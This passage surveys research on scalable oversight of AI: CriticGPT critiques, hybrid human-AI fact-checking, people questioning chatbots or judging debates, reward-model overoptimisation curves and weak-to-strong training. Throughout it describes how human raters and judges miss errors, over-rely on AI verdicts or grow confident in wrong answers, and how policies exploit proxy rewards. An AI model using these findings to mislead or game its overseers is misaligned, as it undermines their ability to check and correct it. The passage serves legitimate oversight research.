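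The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each program and could run it, but CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs. The researchers also tested CriticGPT on bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself and that a contractor had already noticed. On these easier, less serious bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

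Critiques with more comments catch more bugs but also contain more trivial and invented ones. To control this, the researchers sampled 28 candidate critiques for each program and picked the one with the highest

score = predicted quality + λ × number of passages criticised

Suppose a critique with two comments has a predicted quality of 1.5, and one with five comments has a predicted quality of 0.9. If each comment adds 0.1 to the score (λ = 0.1), the critiques score 1.7 and 1.4, so the short one ranks higher. If each comment adds 0.3, they score 2.1 and 2.4, and the long one ranks higher. McAleese and colleagues don't know which λ would lead to the best ratings for training, because finding out would require a separate round of RLHF for each value.

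Some contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it. They often deleted comments and less often added new ones. The edited critiques were more complete than those people wrote alone. Compared with CriticGPT's own critiques, they contained fewer invented bugs but were no more complete. Editing mostly made the critiques more precise, and a bug that CriticGPT missed probably stayed unnoticed.

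CriticGPT also found problems in real training data, most of which was not code. The researchers ran it on answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, they showed the critique to a reviewer, who lowered the answer's rating substantially in 24% of cases. A second contractor who saw no critiques gave "flawless" answers ratings that low only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem. Some reviewers may also have believed flaws that CriticGPT invented.

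In a more direct test, critiques did not significantly improve contractors' choices between two solutions to a difficult programming problem, only one of which passed a set of automatic tests. The contractors had 20 minutes to choose and couldn't run the code. ChatGPT rarely solved such problems, so the researchers sampled it many times to get a correct solution, but they sampled only one critique of each solution. They suspect that this imbalance explains why the critiques didn't help. A similar imbalance could arise in training, which also searches through many outputs for those that score well. A critic that finds the bugs in typical answers may miss the bugs in answers selected by such a search.

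Neither OpenAI experiment tested whether a policy trained on the assisted ratings would write better summaries or code. McAleese and colleagues call this the ideal test but found it too expensive. They also warn that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new ones, which would be systematic if every rater used the same critic.

### Sending uncertain items to people

People working with CriticGPT did not find more bugs than CriticGPT alone. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Rishub Jain, Sophie Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for a way to make people and an AI system together more accurate at fact-checking than the AI alone. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk given before the results were ready, Bridgers (2024) explained that people already find fact-checking difficult, but that its answers are more objective than judgments of quality. The design is a form of sandwiching,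 with trained fact-checkers as the experts.

The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict became the gold label against which the study scored everyone else.

The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that had learned from human demonstrations. It worked in five steps:

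1. It split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searched the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. It selected relevant quotations, which a program checked against the search results.
4. It explained whether the evidence supported each claim.
5. It gave a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.

The researchers ran this process 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted results and used the most common verdict. They took the share of remaining runs that gave this verdict as the AI's confidence. For example, if 20 of the 33 remaining runs gave the verdict "accurate", that verdict was used with a confidence of 0.61.

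The human raters were 475 people from Prolific, a website that recruits participants for research. They could search the web but had no special training in fact-checking. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority verdict and 87.7% for the AI.

But the AI did badly when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority of raters were right 71.3% of the time. The researchers therefore used the human verdict for those sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest, an arrangement they call hybridisation. Its effect on overall accuracy is

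gain = share of items sent to people × (people's accuracy on those items − AI's accuracy on them)

People led by 10.8 points on the 280 sentences, which were 14.6% of the total, so overall accuracy rose by 1.6 points, from 87.7% to 89.3%. In a later round, raters also saw the search results and quotations that the AI had collected. Their majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

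The researchers chose the threshold of 0.62 because it gave some of the best results on these sentences, so it might do slightly worse on new ones. A range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the exact choice was not critical.

### Why majority votes gained so little

If raters made independent mistakes, a majority vote should have helped much more than it did. Suppose five people each judge a sentence correctly with probability 0.75. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

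P(majority right) = 10 × 0.75³ × 0.25² + 5 × 0.75⁴ × 0.25 + 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.90

There are 10 ways to choose which three of the five raters are right, and 5 ways to choose which four are. The observed figure was 80.6%, which suggests that raters tended to make mistakes on the same sentences.

Mixing easy and hard sentences gives a similar result. Suppose raters are right 85% of the time on the easy four-fifths of the sentences and 35% of the time on the hard fifth, perhaps because a popular website repeats a myth. Their average accuracy is still 75%. A majority of five is right about 97% of the time on the easy sentences but only 24% of the time on the hard ones, or 83% overall. With a hundred raters per sentence, overall accuracy would drop to about 80%, because the majority would almost always be wrong about the hard sentences.

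Shared misconceptions are only one possible explanation. If raters all knew the answer for the same half of the sentences and guessed on the rest, they would also average 75%, and a majority vote wouldn't help. The calculation assumes exactly five equally skilled raters who choose between two verdicts. In the study, sentences had 5.5 ratings on average, raters had more than two options, and tied votes counted as "inaccurate". The study's appendix gives a higher figure for the same majority vote, 84.7%, but that is still about five points below what independent errors would produce.

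### What the rater should see

The assistant was right only 60.5% of the time, less often than unassisted raters, so its help might be expected to make raters less accurate. To find out which parts of its output were useful, the researchers divided raters into ten groups. One group worked unassisted, and the other nine each saw a different selection from the fact-check, along with warnings that the material could be misleading.

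The table shows the accuracy of individual raters in five of the groups on the 280 uncertain sentences. "No clear change" means the difference from the unassisted group was not statistically significant.

| Material shown to the rater | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change | 68.7% |
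| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The above, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
| Two full fact-checks for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change | 64.9% |

The 45% is an estimate from the other two figures in its row. It shows over-reliance, since raters who saw the AI's wrong verdict and its reasons did much worse than raters who saw nothing from the AI. Adding the AI's confidence to this display didn't solve the problem, nor did showing only a verdict and a confidence score. Raters who saw only a verdict, or only evidence and reasoning, also scored lower when the AI was wrong, but not significantly.

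Search results with quoted evidence were the only display that improved raters' accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong. One reason may be that the AI can find a useful page but draw the wrong conclusion from it. A rater who sees the page but not the conclusion can still get the answer right.

The two opposing fact-checks, a simple form of debate, didn't cause over-reliance, but they didn't help raters either. They had twice as much text as the next longest display, so raters may have ignored them.

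These figures also suggest roughly when it might help to show raters the AI's verdicts. Compared with showing evidence alone, adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised raters' accuracy by 6.7 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 19 points when it was wrong. The addition would improve accuracy overall only if the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. But above about 76%, the AI alone would be more accurate than a single rater who saw its verdict, so the fuller display would be the best choice only between those two figures. The calculation assumes that raters' accuracy within each column would stay the same on easier sentences, though it would probably rise. It also ignores the benefit of majority votes.

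Evidence had a modest, uncertain advantage over no assistance (p = 0.023). If none of the nine displays had any effect and their comparisons with the baseline were independent, at least one would still show a result this strong nearly a fifth of the time. The over-reliance on reasoning with verdicts is much better established (p < 0.001).

In a further test, the researchers offered to double raters' hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Unassisted raters then did better on the sentences the AI got wrong (67.1% instead of 61.4%), but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were still misled. Raters also took longer per sentence with every kind of assistance than with none.

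### Practised raters gained nothing

A third wave of experiments used the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice at fact-checking. Unassisted individuals correctly judged 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% at the start. Hybridisation with their majority votes reached 90.3% accuracy, still better than the AI alone.

Evidence no longer made a significant difference. Hybridisation with evidence-assisted raters reached 90.5%. The fullest display, which showed reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered raters' individual accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences to 70.0%, compared with 74.1% without assistance.

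This makes the earlier gain from 89.3% to 91.3% harder to interpret. The first figure came from the first wave and the second from a later round open to everyone who had already taken part, so the later raters may have been more practised as well as better informed. In the third wave, where assisted and unassisted raters worked over the same period, the difference was only 0.2 points. The evidence is stronger for hybridisation than for assistance, because hybridisation beat the AI alone in both waves.

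*Human-AI Complementarity* concludes that developers would have to keep adapting their assistants as raters improve. A display that helps a new rater may distract the same person a few months later. For a developer with a stable group of raters, practice might be a cheaper way to improve their performance, at least on a task like this one, where unassisted individuals gained 7.6 points between the first and third waves.

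### Attempts to repeat the result on other tasks

Jain has since led two attempts to extend these methods from fact-checking to a wider range of tasks, and both largely failed. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, including graduate-level science, long stories and conversations in which somebody may be lying. More than 420 people and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered them. On the questions in the main test, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority was right 49.9% of the time. Hybridisation reached 69.3%, which is 0.4 points better than the AI alone, or about four questions out of 952.

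People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect choice of which questions to send to people could have raised the AI's accuracy by at most 8.9 points. The AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions those were. On a set of questions where its confidence was lowest, the AI was right 37.7% of the time and unassisted people 28.4%, so sending those questions to people would have lowered accuracy. These questions were hard for both people and the AI, whereas in the fact-checking study people did better than the AI on the sentences where its confidence was low.

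The researchers also tried two kinds of assistance on the low-confidence questions. In the first, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's, but mostly because they adopted correct suggestions. They gained 17.4 points where the AI's suggestions were correct, but did not gain significantly where the AI was wrong.

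The second method split each question into smaller ones and asked people to answer those the AI was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long stories and by 10 on fact-finding questions, but did not raise it on the three sets of questions about deception. Xu and colleagues suggest that the smaller questions were about the topic of a conversation rather than whether anyone was being deceptive. All these results come from a small sample, with only 122 low-confidence questions in the final test.

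In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) chose tasks on which AI models still made many mistakes, such as spotting deceptive behaviour and unsafe plans. Their 416 raters judged 3,957 items. The majority answer of unassisted raters was correct on 62.5% of items, and a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was correct on 65.3%. The raters were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of items, so using the correct answer whenever either had it would have raised accuracy to 78.0%.

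No automatic method came close to this. The researchers tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and types of assistance. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing its test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points lower than that of the more accurate source alone.

Assistance made people less useful as a check on the AI. In one condition, raters saw three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, without its confidence levels, to discourage them from following its first choice. Their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on items Sonnet got wrong and rose by 7.3 points on items it got right. Because Sonnet was right on about two-thirds of the items, overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But the share of items on which people could correct Sonnet dropped from 12.7% to about 7%. A method that split items into smaller questions,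 with help from Gemini, had a similar effect, though overall accuracy rose to 64.5%. Unassisted raters recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans, while assisted raters recognised 81.2% or 84.9%, depending on the method.

A developer who looked only at raters' average accuracy could miss this loss. If an AI grader already scores every item, a rater adds value only by catching the grader's mistakes.

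Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons don't establish that the assistance caused the differences. The assistants couldn't search the web, but the AI models that the study compared people with could on factual tasks. The lack of search may help explain why the three-answer display lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on one set of factual questions. Neither follow-up tested search results and quotations without a verdict, the display that worked best in the fact-checking study, so neither shows that this display would fail on other tasks.

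One finding supports keeping people involved. People's mistakes overlapped less with an AI model's than Sonnet's and Gemini's mistakes did with each other. If each case had gone to whichever member of a pair would get it right, a person and an AI model would have reached 78% or 79% accuracy, compared with 75% for the two AI models. People still know things that a second AI model doesn't, but developers have no reliable way to tell when to use the person's answer instead of the model's.

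### Tasks without a known answer

Like any sandwiching experiment, the fact-checking study can't show whether assistance would help on tasks that nobody can check. If the AI was right about a sentence and the trained fact-checkers were wrong, the researchers counted the AI's verdict as a mistake. They expect such studies to become harder as AI improves, because fewer experts will be able to supply the gold labels. The follow-ups also depended on known answers. Shi and colleagues accepted datasets whose labels were at least 90% accurate, so the label errors could be larger than many of the gains researchers hoped to find in these studies.

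Planting flaws avoids part of this problem because the person who inserted a bug knows it is there. But an inserted bug can only be as subtle as a person can make it, and McAleese and colleagues note that inserted bugs differ from the ones models make naturally.

Saunders and colleagues describe how critics might in principle extend what people can judge. Suppose there is a common type of security hole that no human knows about. People would wrongly judge programs with this hole to be secure, and a model trained on their answers would learn the same mistake. But if a critic explained the hole in terms people understood, they might be able to confirm that it was real. None of these experiments included a flaw that was unknown to everyone beforehand.

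For questions about values, it is unclear what would count as a gold label. *Human-AI Complementarity* argues that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences. In an online discussion of the work by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, a commenter objected that people give different answers in different contexts and sometimes disagree with their own answers on reflection. Bridgers and colleagues replied that they meant only that people are the source of information about human values, even when that information is hard to elicit. They suggested replacing quick ratings with discussion among carefully chosen people, using an AI system to point out inconsistencies. The commenter doubted that this would produce a single right answer, because people's conclusions also depend on what they happen to have read and how the arguments are framed.

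## Experiments in which people question a model or judge a debate

A critique model gives raters a list of comments. Raters could instead ask a model their own questions, or listen to two AI systems argue for opposite answers and decide which is right. Researchers have tried both methods with people who lacked the knowledge or time to find the answers alone.

### Questioning an unreliable chatbot

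In 2022, Bowman and colleagues ran the first test of Cotra's sandwiching design. Participants answered four-option multiple-choice questions. Some got exam questions on school, university and professional subjects from a collection called MMLU. Others got the five-minute questions about long stories, from a collection called QuALITY. Both groups could ask an Anthropic chatbot anything. They could also reset the conversation, which cleared the chatbot's earlier replies, and ask again to see whether it gave the same answer.

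| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Chatbot alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Group vote, each person with chatbot | 78.0% | 86.0% |

In the best method, the chatbot wrote out its reasoning 20 times for each question, and a reward model picked which version to use. People who could question the chatbot still scored about ten points higher than the chatbot did with this method. They also outscored people working alone, by 18 points on the exams and 28 on the stories.

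Participants said that on exam questions they asked for definitions and specific facts before asking for the answer, so that a wrong answer wouldn't sway them early on. Some said they reset the conversation and asked about each option separately, as a true-or-false question. On the stories, they asked for a quotation and then searched the text for it.

They also accepted some false claims that sounded confident. Their average confidence on exam questions rose from 54% to 80% with the chatbot's help, so they went from slightly underestimating their accuracy to slightly overestimating it. Even on the 84 exam questions where the group vote had the highest possible confidence, it was right only 81% of the time.

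The human results come from only four participants per task, because the researchers excluded one person from each group who had scored far higher than the others without the chatbot (84% on the exams and 89% on the stories). This was reasonable, since sandwiching needs people who know less than the model, but it removed the people the chatbot was least likely to help. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which a real rater wouldn't. This probably made little difference, since their accuracy improved by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves.

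### Knowing some answers and deferring on the rest

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) analyzed the transcripts to find out why people had done so well. On the exam questions, participants sent the chatbot an average of 4.52 messages when they answered correctly and 5.60 when they answered incorrectly. They were most accurate when they sent no messages. The same pattern appeared in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model. If careful questioning had produced the gains, longer conversations might have been associated with better answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answer to the rest.

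That strategy can work well without any skill at judging the chatbot. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers and defers to a model that is right on 75% of the others:

accuracy = 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.825

If the model is also right on 75% of the questions the person knows, it scores 75% alone, and the person adds 7.5 points. In general,

gain = share of answers the person knows × model's error rate on those questions

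Once the model knows everything the person knows, it makes no errors on those questions and the gain disappears. The model alone now scores 82.5%, the same as the pair, and the person has no way to find its remaining mistakes.

Bowman and colleagues' exam results fit this account closely. A person who scores 57.2% alone on four-option questions could know 43% of the answers and guess the rest. If they deferred to a chatbot that was right 57.2% of the time instead of guessing, they would score 75.6%. The participants scored 75.4%. The match may be partly luck, because the calculation assumes that people know exactly which answers they know, and that the chatbot is equally accurate on questions they can and can't answer. It would probably be less accurate on the ones they can't, in which case some of the gain must have come from good questioning.

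Long conversations may also be linked to wrong answers because people tend to ask more about hard questions, which they get wrong more often whether or not asking helps.

The story questions are better evidence that questioning a model helps. The stories were fictional and participants had no time to read them in full, so they could rarely have known the answers beforehand. Long conversations were not associated with worse answers on these questions, and the gain over the chatbot's best result was just as large. However, participants could check a quotation against the text in seconds, and a rater with no text to check, or no knowledge of the subject, is in a weaker position.

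### When research makes people surer of a wrong answer

Recchia and colleagues then chose questions that few participants could answer alone. The extended version of their paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), describes a preliminary experiment in which 192 people questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 about medicine, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an invented language. Each person got four two-option questions, chosen so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three.

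People were right 55% of the time before they talked to the model and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by accepting its direct answer every time. Half of them had first read arguments from the model for both options. This group reached 73% and the other group 69%, but the amount they improved did not differ significantly. The people who read both arguments did better on the questions the model got wrong, but this analysis was not planned in advance, so the result is tentative.

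In 72 conversations, a person reached the right answer even though the model's direct answer was wrong. In 40 of these, the person had caught the model contradicting itself or had pieced the answer together from several replies. In 20 others, the model argued for the right answer during the conversation. Both routes depend on the model being inconsistent, so neither would expose a model that consistently makes the same mistake.

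The main experiment gave people much more time and let them search the web. It had 106 freelancers from the UK, who each worked through 48 two-option questions on surgery, Lojban and the same two areas of law. For each question, a participant

1. estimated the probability that each option was right;
2. read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, knowing that it was right most of the time but not always;
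3. revised the estimate;
4. spent about 20 minutes on web research, without using AI;
5. gave a final estimate.

Half of the participants also saw six research questions that GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer. For a Lojban sentence about crying at a funeral, for example, GPT-4 suggested looking up the exact meaning of the one word that differed between the two translations.

GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants given research questions written by GPT-4 were right on 73%, and those without them on 74%. Each person spent about 16 hours on research, but participants did no better than if they had accepted all of GPT-4's answers without checking them. Weak research questions were part of the reason. Experts thought that only 39% of those written for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

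Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports one's existing beliefs. One participant who had become more confident in a wrong answer to a legal question explained, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

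People who look for a mistake in an answer and find none can reasonably trust it more, but they may miss an error because a wrong answer usually contains many true statements. For example, an explanation might quote a rule of evidence correctly but misapply it, so a person who looks up the rule finds it just as described. In the first of the experiment's two waves, the instructions encouraged this kind of checking by requiring people who finished early to spend the remaining minutes verifying claims in GPT-4's answer. Confidence rose more when GPT-4 was right than when it was wrong, so the research was somewhat informative, but not enough to make people reject the wrong answers.

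Offering $15 for each correct answer in the second wave made little visible difference, and confidence in wrong answers still rose. The research questions lowered accuracy by about two points in the first wave and had no significant effect on it in the second.

Ten more people did the same task with web search alone and never saw GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their individual scores varied far more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored only 50% and 58%. These ten people were not randomly assigned, so the comparison is weak evidence, but seeing the answer first seems to have pulled people towards the model's own accuracy, which helped the weakest participants and held back the best. Holding back the best raters matters most to a developer who wants ratings that expose a model's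 mistakes. Developers could record a rater's own judgment before showing them the model's answer, though raters may still guess what a capable model would say.

### Debates about a text the judge can't see

A person who questions one model hears only one side. In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a less knowledgeable judge decides between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

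*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early experiments with human judges, which gave mixed results. Parrish and others (2022) tested debates of one and two turns about QuALITY stories to which judges had limited access, and the debates did not make the judges more accurate. Michael and others (2023) gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see. Their judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. Khan and others (2024) kept the hidden text and used AI models as debaters. Human judges again benefited substantially from debate, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the results.

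An honest debater has a strong advantage when the judge cannot see the text under debate. Suppose the judge has to decide whether a character in a story betrayed her brother. One debater quotes a letter in which she reveals where he is hiding. The other can quote an earlier scene in which the brother asks her to send that letter as a trap. A single adviser arguing that she betrayed him could leave out that scene, and the judge would never learn of it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the judges' errors with human advisers in Michael and others' experiment to the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence.

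These results are therefore encouraging mainly for raters who lack access to facts. An opponent who can quote a log would make it harder for an agent to conceal a failed installation. But the judge of the story can see why the scene matters just by reading it, whereas a lay judge of a dispute about surgery might read every relevant passage and still not know which debater had understood it.

### What debate has to beat

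In the experiments by Michael and others and by Khan and others, the researchers assigned the adviser a side. It argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would score 50%. In open consultancy, the adviser argues for its own answer, so a judge who always believed it would get the same score as the adviser. Open consultancy is much closer to ordinary RLHF, where the rater sees the model's own answer.

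The difference can decide which method wins. A judge's accuracy with an adviser is

accuracy = c × a + (1 − c) × (1 − b)

where c is the share of the adviser's answers that are right, a is the share of right answers the judge accepts, and b is the judge's false positive rate. Take a gullible judge who accepts 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones:

| Adviser | Adviser is right | Judge is right |
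|---|---|---|
| Side assigned by the researchers | 50% | 60% |
| Chooses its own side | 75% | 75% |
| Chooses its own side, stronger model | 90% | 84% |

If the same judge scored 70% after watching debates, that score would be ten points higher than with the adviser in the first row and lower than with the other two, even though the judge is equally gullible in every row. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), which tested debates with language models as judges, acknowledges that consultancy with assigned sides is probably a weak baseline for this reason.

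Debate's lead over consultancy also changes as models improve. Khan and others found that judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, which made judges less accurate when the adviser was assigned a side, and so widened debate's lead. In open consultancy, where the adviser chooses its side, a stronger adviser is also right more often, so trusting it leads to fewer mistakes.

Assigning sides is still useful because it produces as many arguments for wrong answers as for right ones. Researchers can then measure how well judges resist those for wrong answers without waiting for a good model to make enough mistakes. Assigned sides also come closer to the case of a model that tries to mislead, since nobody could assume how often such a model would be right.

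In the original, tougher version of open consultancy, defined by Roger (2024), developers also train the adviser and reward it according to how strongly the judge believes it. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that such training could raise the judge's false positive rate. Recchia and colleagues' participants couldn't beat even an adviser without this training.

### Debate when nothing is hidden

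More recent experiments have tested whether debate can correct beliefs that people already hold. Rahman and others (2025) used claims about COVID-19 and climate change, and compared judges who began with mainstream views to judges who began as sceptics. Carro and colleagues chose less familiar subjects, such as mirror molecules and supersonic aircraft, and recruited people online, 507 of whom remained after exclusions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each, and neither debater had a text that the judge couldn't see.

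Judges had to decide which of two statements was true. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the country had funded exploratory research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable. Each judge chose before and after the debate. A separate group chose before and after questioning a single adviser, whose side the researchers had assigned.

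| | Right before | Right after | Wrong judges who switched | Right judges who switched | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 | 58 to 68 |
| Single adviser (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 | 57 to 73 |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028). The single adviser changed the minds of about four in ten judges, whether they started out right or wrong, and left both groups more confident. Debate changed the minds of about a third of the judges who started out wrong but only a tenth of those who started out right. This is the clearest sign that the debates helped judges tell which statement was true.

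The final scores are less impressive. The debate group started ten points lower and finished nine points higher, but a gap that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time in groups of this size. Judges who began with a false belief about the whole subject, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, improved from 20% to 44% correct, so more than half still chose the false statement after reading a debate in which one side told the truth.

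Combining several judges' answers improved accuracy. Carro and colleagues sorted individual judgments into 72 groups of three, each from people who had read the same debate, and took a majority vote in each group. The votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it, or 65.3% when more confident judges counted for more. Voting helped only because the debate had first moved most judges towards the truth. Letting people discuss the debate before making a final choice did not improve accuracy. Judges were right 61.3% of the time overall, but 75% of the time when their confidence was at least 85 out of 100, which was true of about a quarter of judgments. A developer could train only on those judgments.

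The task may have favoured the honest side. The researchers required the debater with the false statement to also defend the false general belief, so it had to argue that supersonic airliners never worked, even though its opponent could bring up Concorde. A fact that outsiders recognise so easily rarely settles a dispute between specialists. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves from published sources, without having experts verify them.

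### Has anything beaten open consultancy?

Recchia and colleagues wrote that they knew of no public test in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model (one of the most capable available). Carro and colleagues' later experiment doesn't provide one, since their adviser argued for assigned sides. Their figures suggest that debate would have been less accurate than open consultancy. Five commercial AI models that answered the same questions before any debate were right 85% to 93% of the time, so a person who accepted one of those answers would have done far better than the debate judges, who were right 57.6% of the time. Hybridisation did beat Google DeepMind's AI fact-checker alone, but that experiment didn't test whether it helps people judge every answer.

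Accuracy may be the wrong thing to compare, however. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time. A rater who accepts every answer is also right 95% of the time, but rewards right and wrong answers equally, so the model learns nothing from the ratings. Now suppose a debate helps the rater catch half of the wrong answers but also leads them to reject 3% of the right ones. The rater's accuracy falls slightly, to 94.7%, but right answers now receive a higher average reward than wrong ones.

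Limited evidence suggests that hearing both sides has this effect. In the preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who read arguments for both options did better when the model was wrong, but not significantly better overall. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* reports a similar pattern with AI judges. When an opponent argued against the model's chosen answer, the judges followed that answer less often and did slightly worse when it was right.

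## Simulations in which weak models stand in for human raters

Experiments with people usually measure one gap in ability between rater and model, because researchers can't make a person slightly less able and run the study again. When a weak AI model acts as the rater and a stronger one as the model being rated, researchers can test many gaps by varying the size of each. They can also collect far more judgments than people could supply. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, for example, used about five million model calls. Results across many gaps may suggest what happens when models are further ahead of their raters, provided weak models make roughly the same kinds of mistakes as people.

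### How much training a reward model can withstand

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far developers can optimise against a reward model before the answers get worse. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT as the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers. They then optimised a policy against each proxy. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

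They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The gold score followed a different formula for each:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

Here a and b are constants fitted to the results, and d measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. It is the square root of the average of ln(p_new / p_start), and the usual RLHF penalty limits that average. For best-of-n, the average is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

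Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.25, values invented for illustration. The gold score of best-of-n then peaks at 1.0 when d is 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 148 answers. Picking the best of 60,000 raises d to about 3.2 and lowers the gold score to 0.66. The researchers chose the formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it predicted the results well when they later went up to 60,000.

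Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training but didn't overoptimise sooner. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model had the same effect as stopping training early and didn't raise the gold score at a given distance from that model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

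They also calculated, but did not test, what developers might gain by periodically collecting fresh ratings and retraining the reward model. If a and b stay the same in every round, dividing the training into k rounds adds b × d × ln k to the final gold score.

The gold model stands in for the human raters, so the curves show the gap between the proxy reward and the human reward. They leave out the gap between the human reward and the true reward. Gao and colleagues call this omission the main limitation of their work. The earlier worked example of overoptimisation made the opposite simplification by assuming a perfect reward model and mistaken raters.

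*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula to methods that train directly on people's choices without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. A simpler quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the formula may matter less than the rise and fall it describes. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect. Developers therefore can't use these curves to calculate how much further they could train by buying twice as many ratings.

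### Strong models trained on weak labels

A model trained on mistaken labels might learn to repeat the mistakes, or it might work out what the labels were meant to show and do better than whoever supplied them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) tested this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family. Training the largest model took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest.

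They first trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a large model on those labels, and a second copy of the large model on correct answers to find out how well it could do. Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy of the copy trained on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A student that only reproduces its supervisor's answers has a PGR of 0.

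| Task | Ordinary training on weak labels | With the most successful changes |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment | Often about half the gap | Nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Almost none with the weakest supervisors, over 40% when the gap was small | Higher, especially for the largest students |
| Predicting people's choices between ChatGPT replies | About 10% | 10 to 20 points higher |

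Student models outperformed the weaker models that supervised them in nearly every case. Burns and colleagues suggest that a strong model already represents many of the relevant concepts, so the labels only have to indicate which concept to use. The change that helped most on the language tasks rewarded the student for confident predictions, even when they contradicted the labels.

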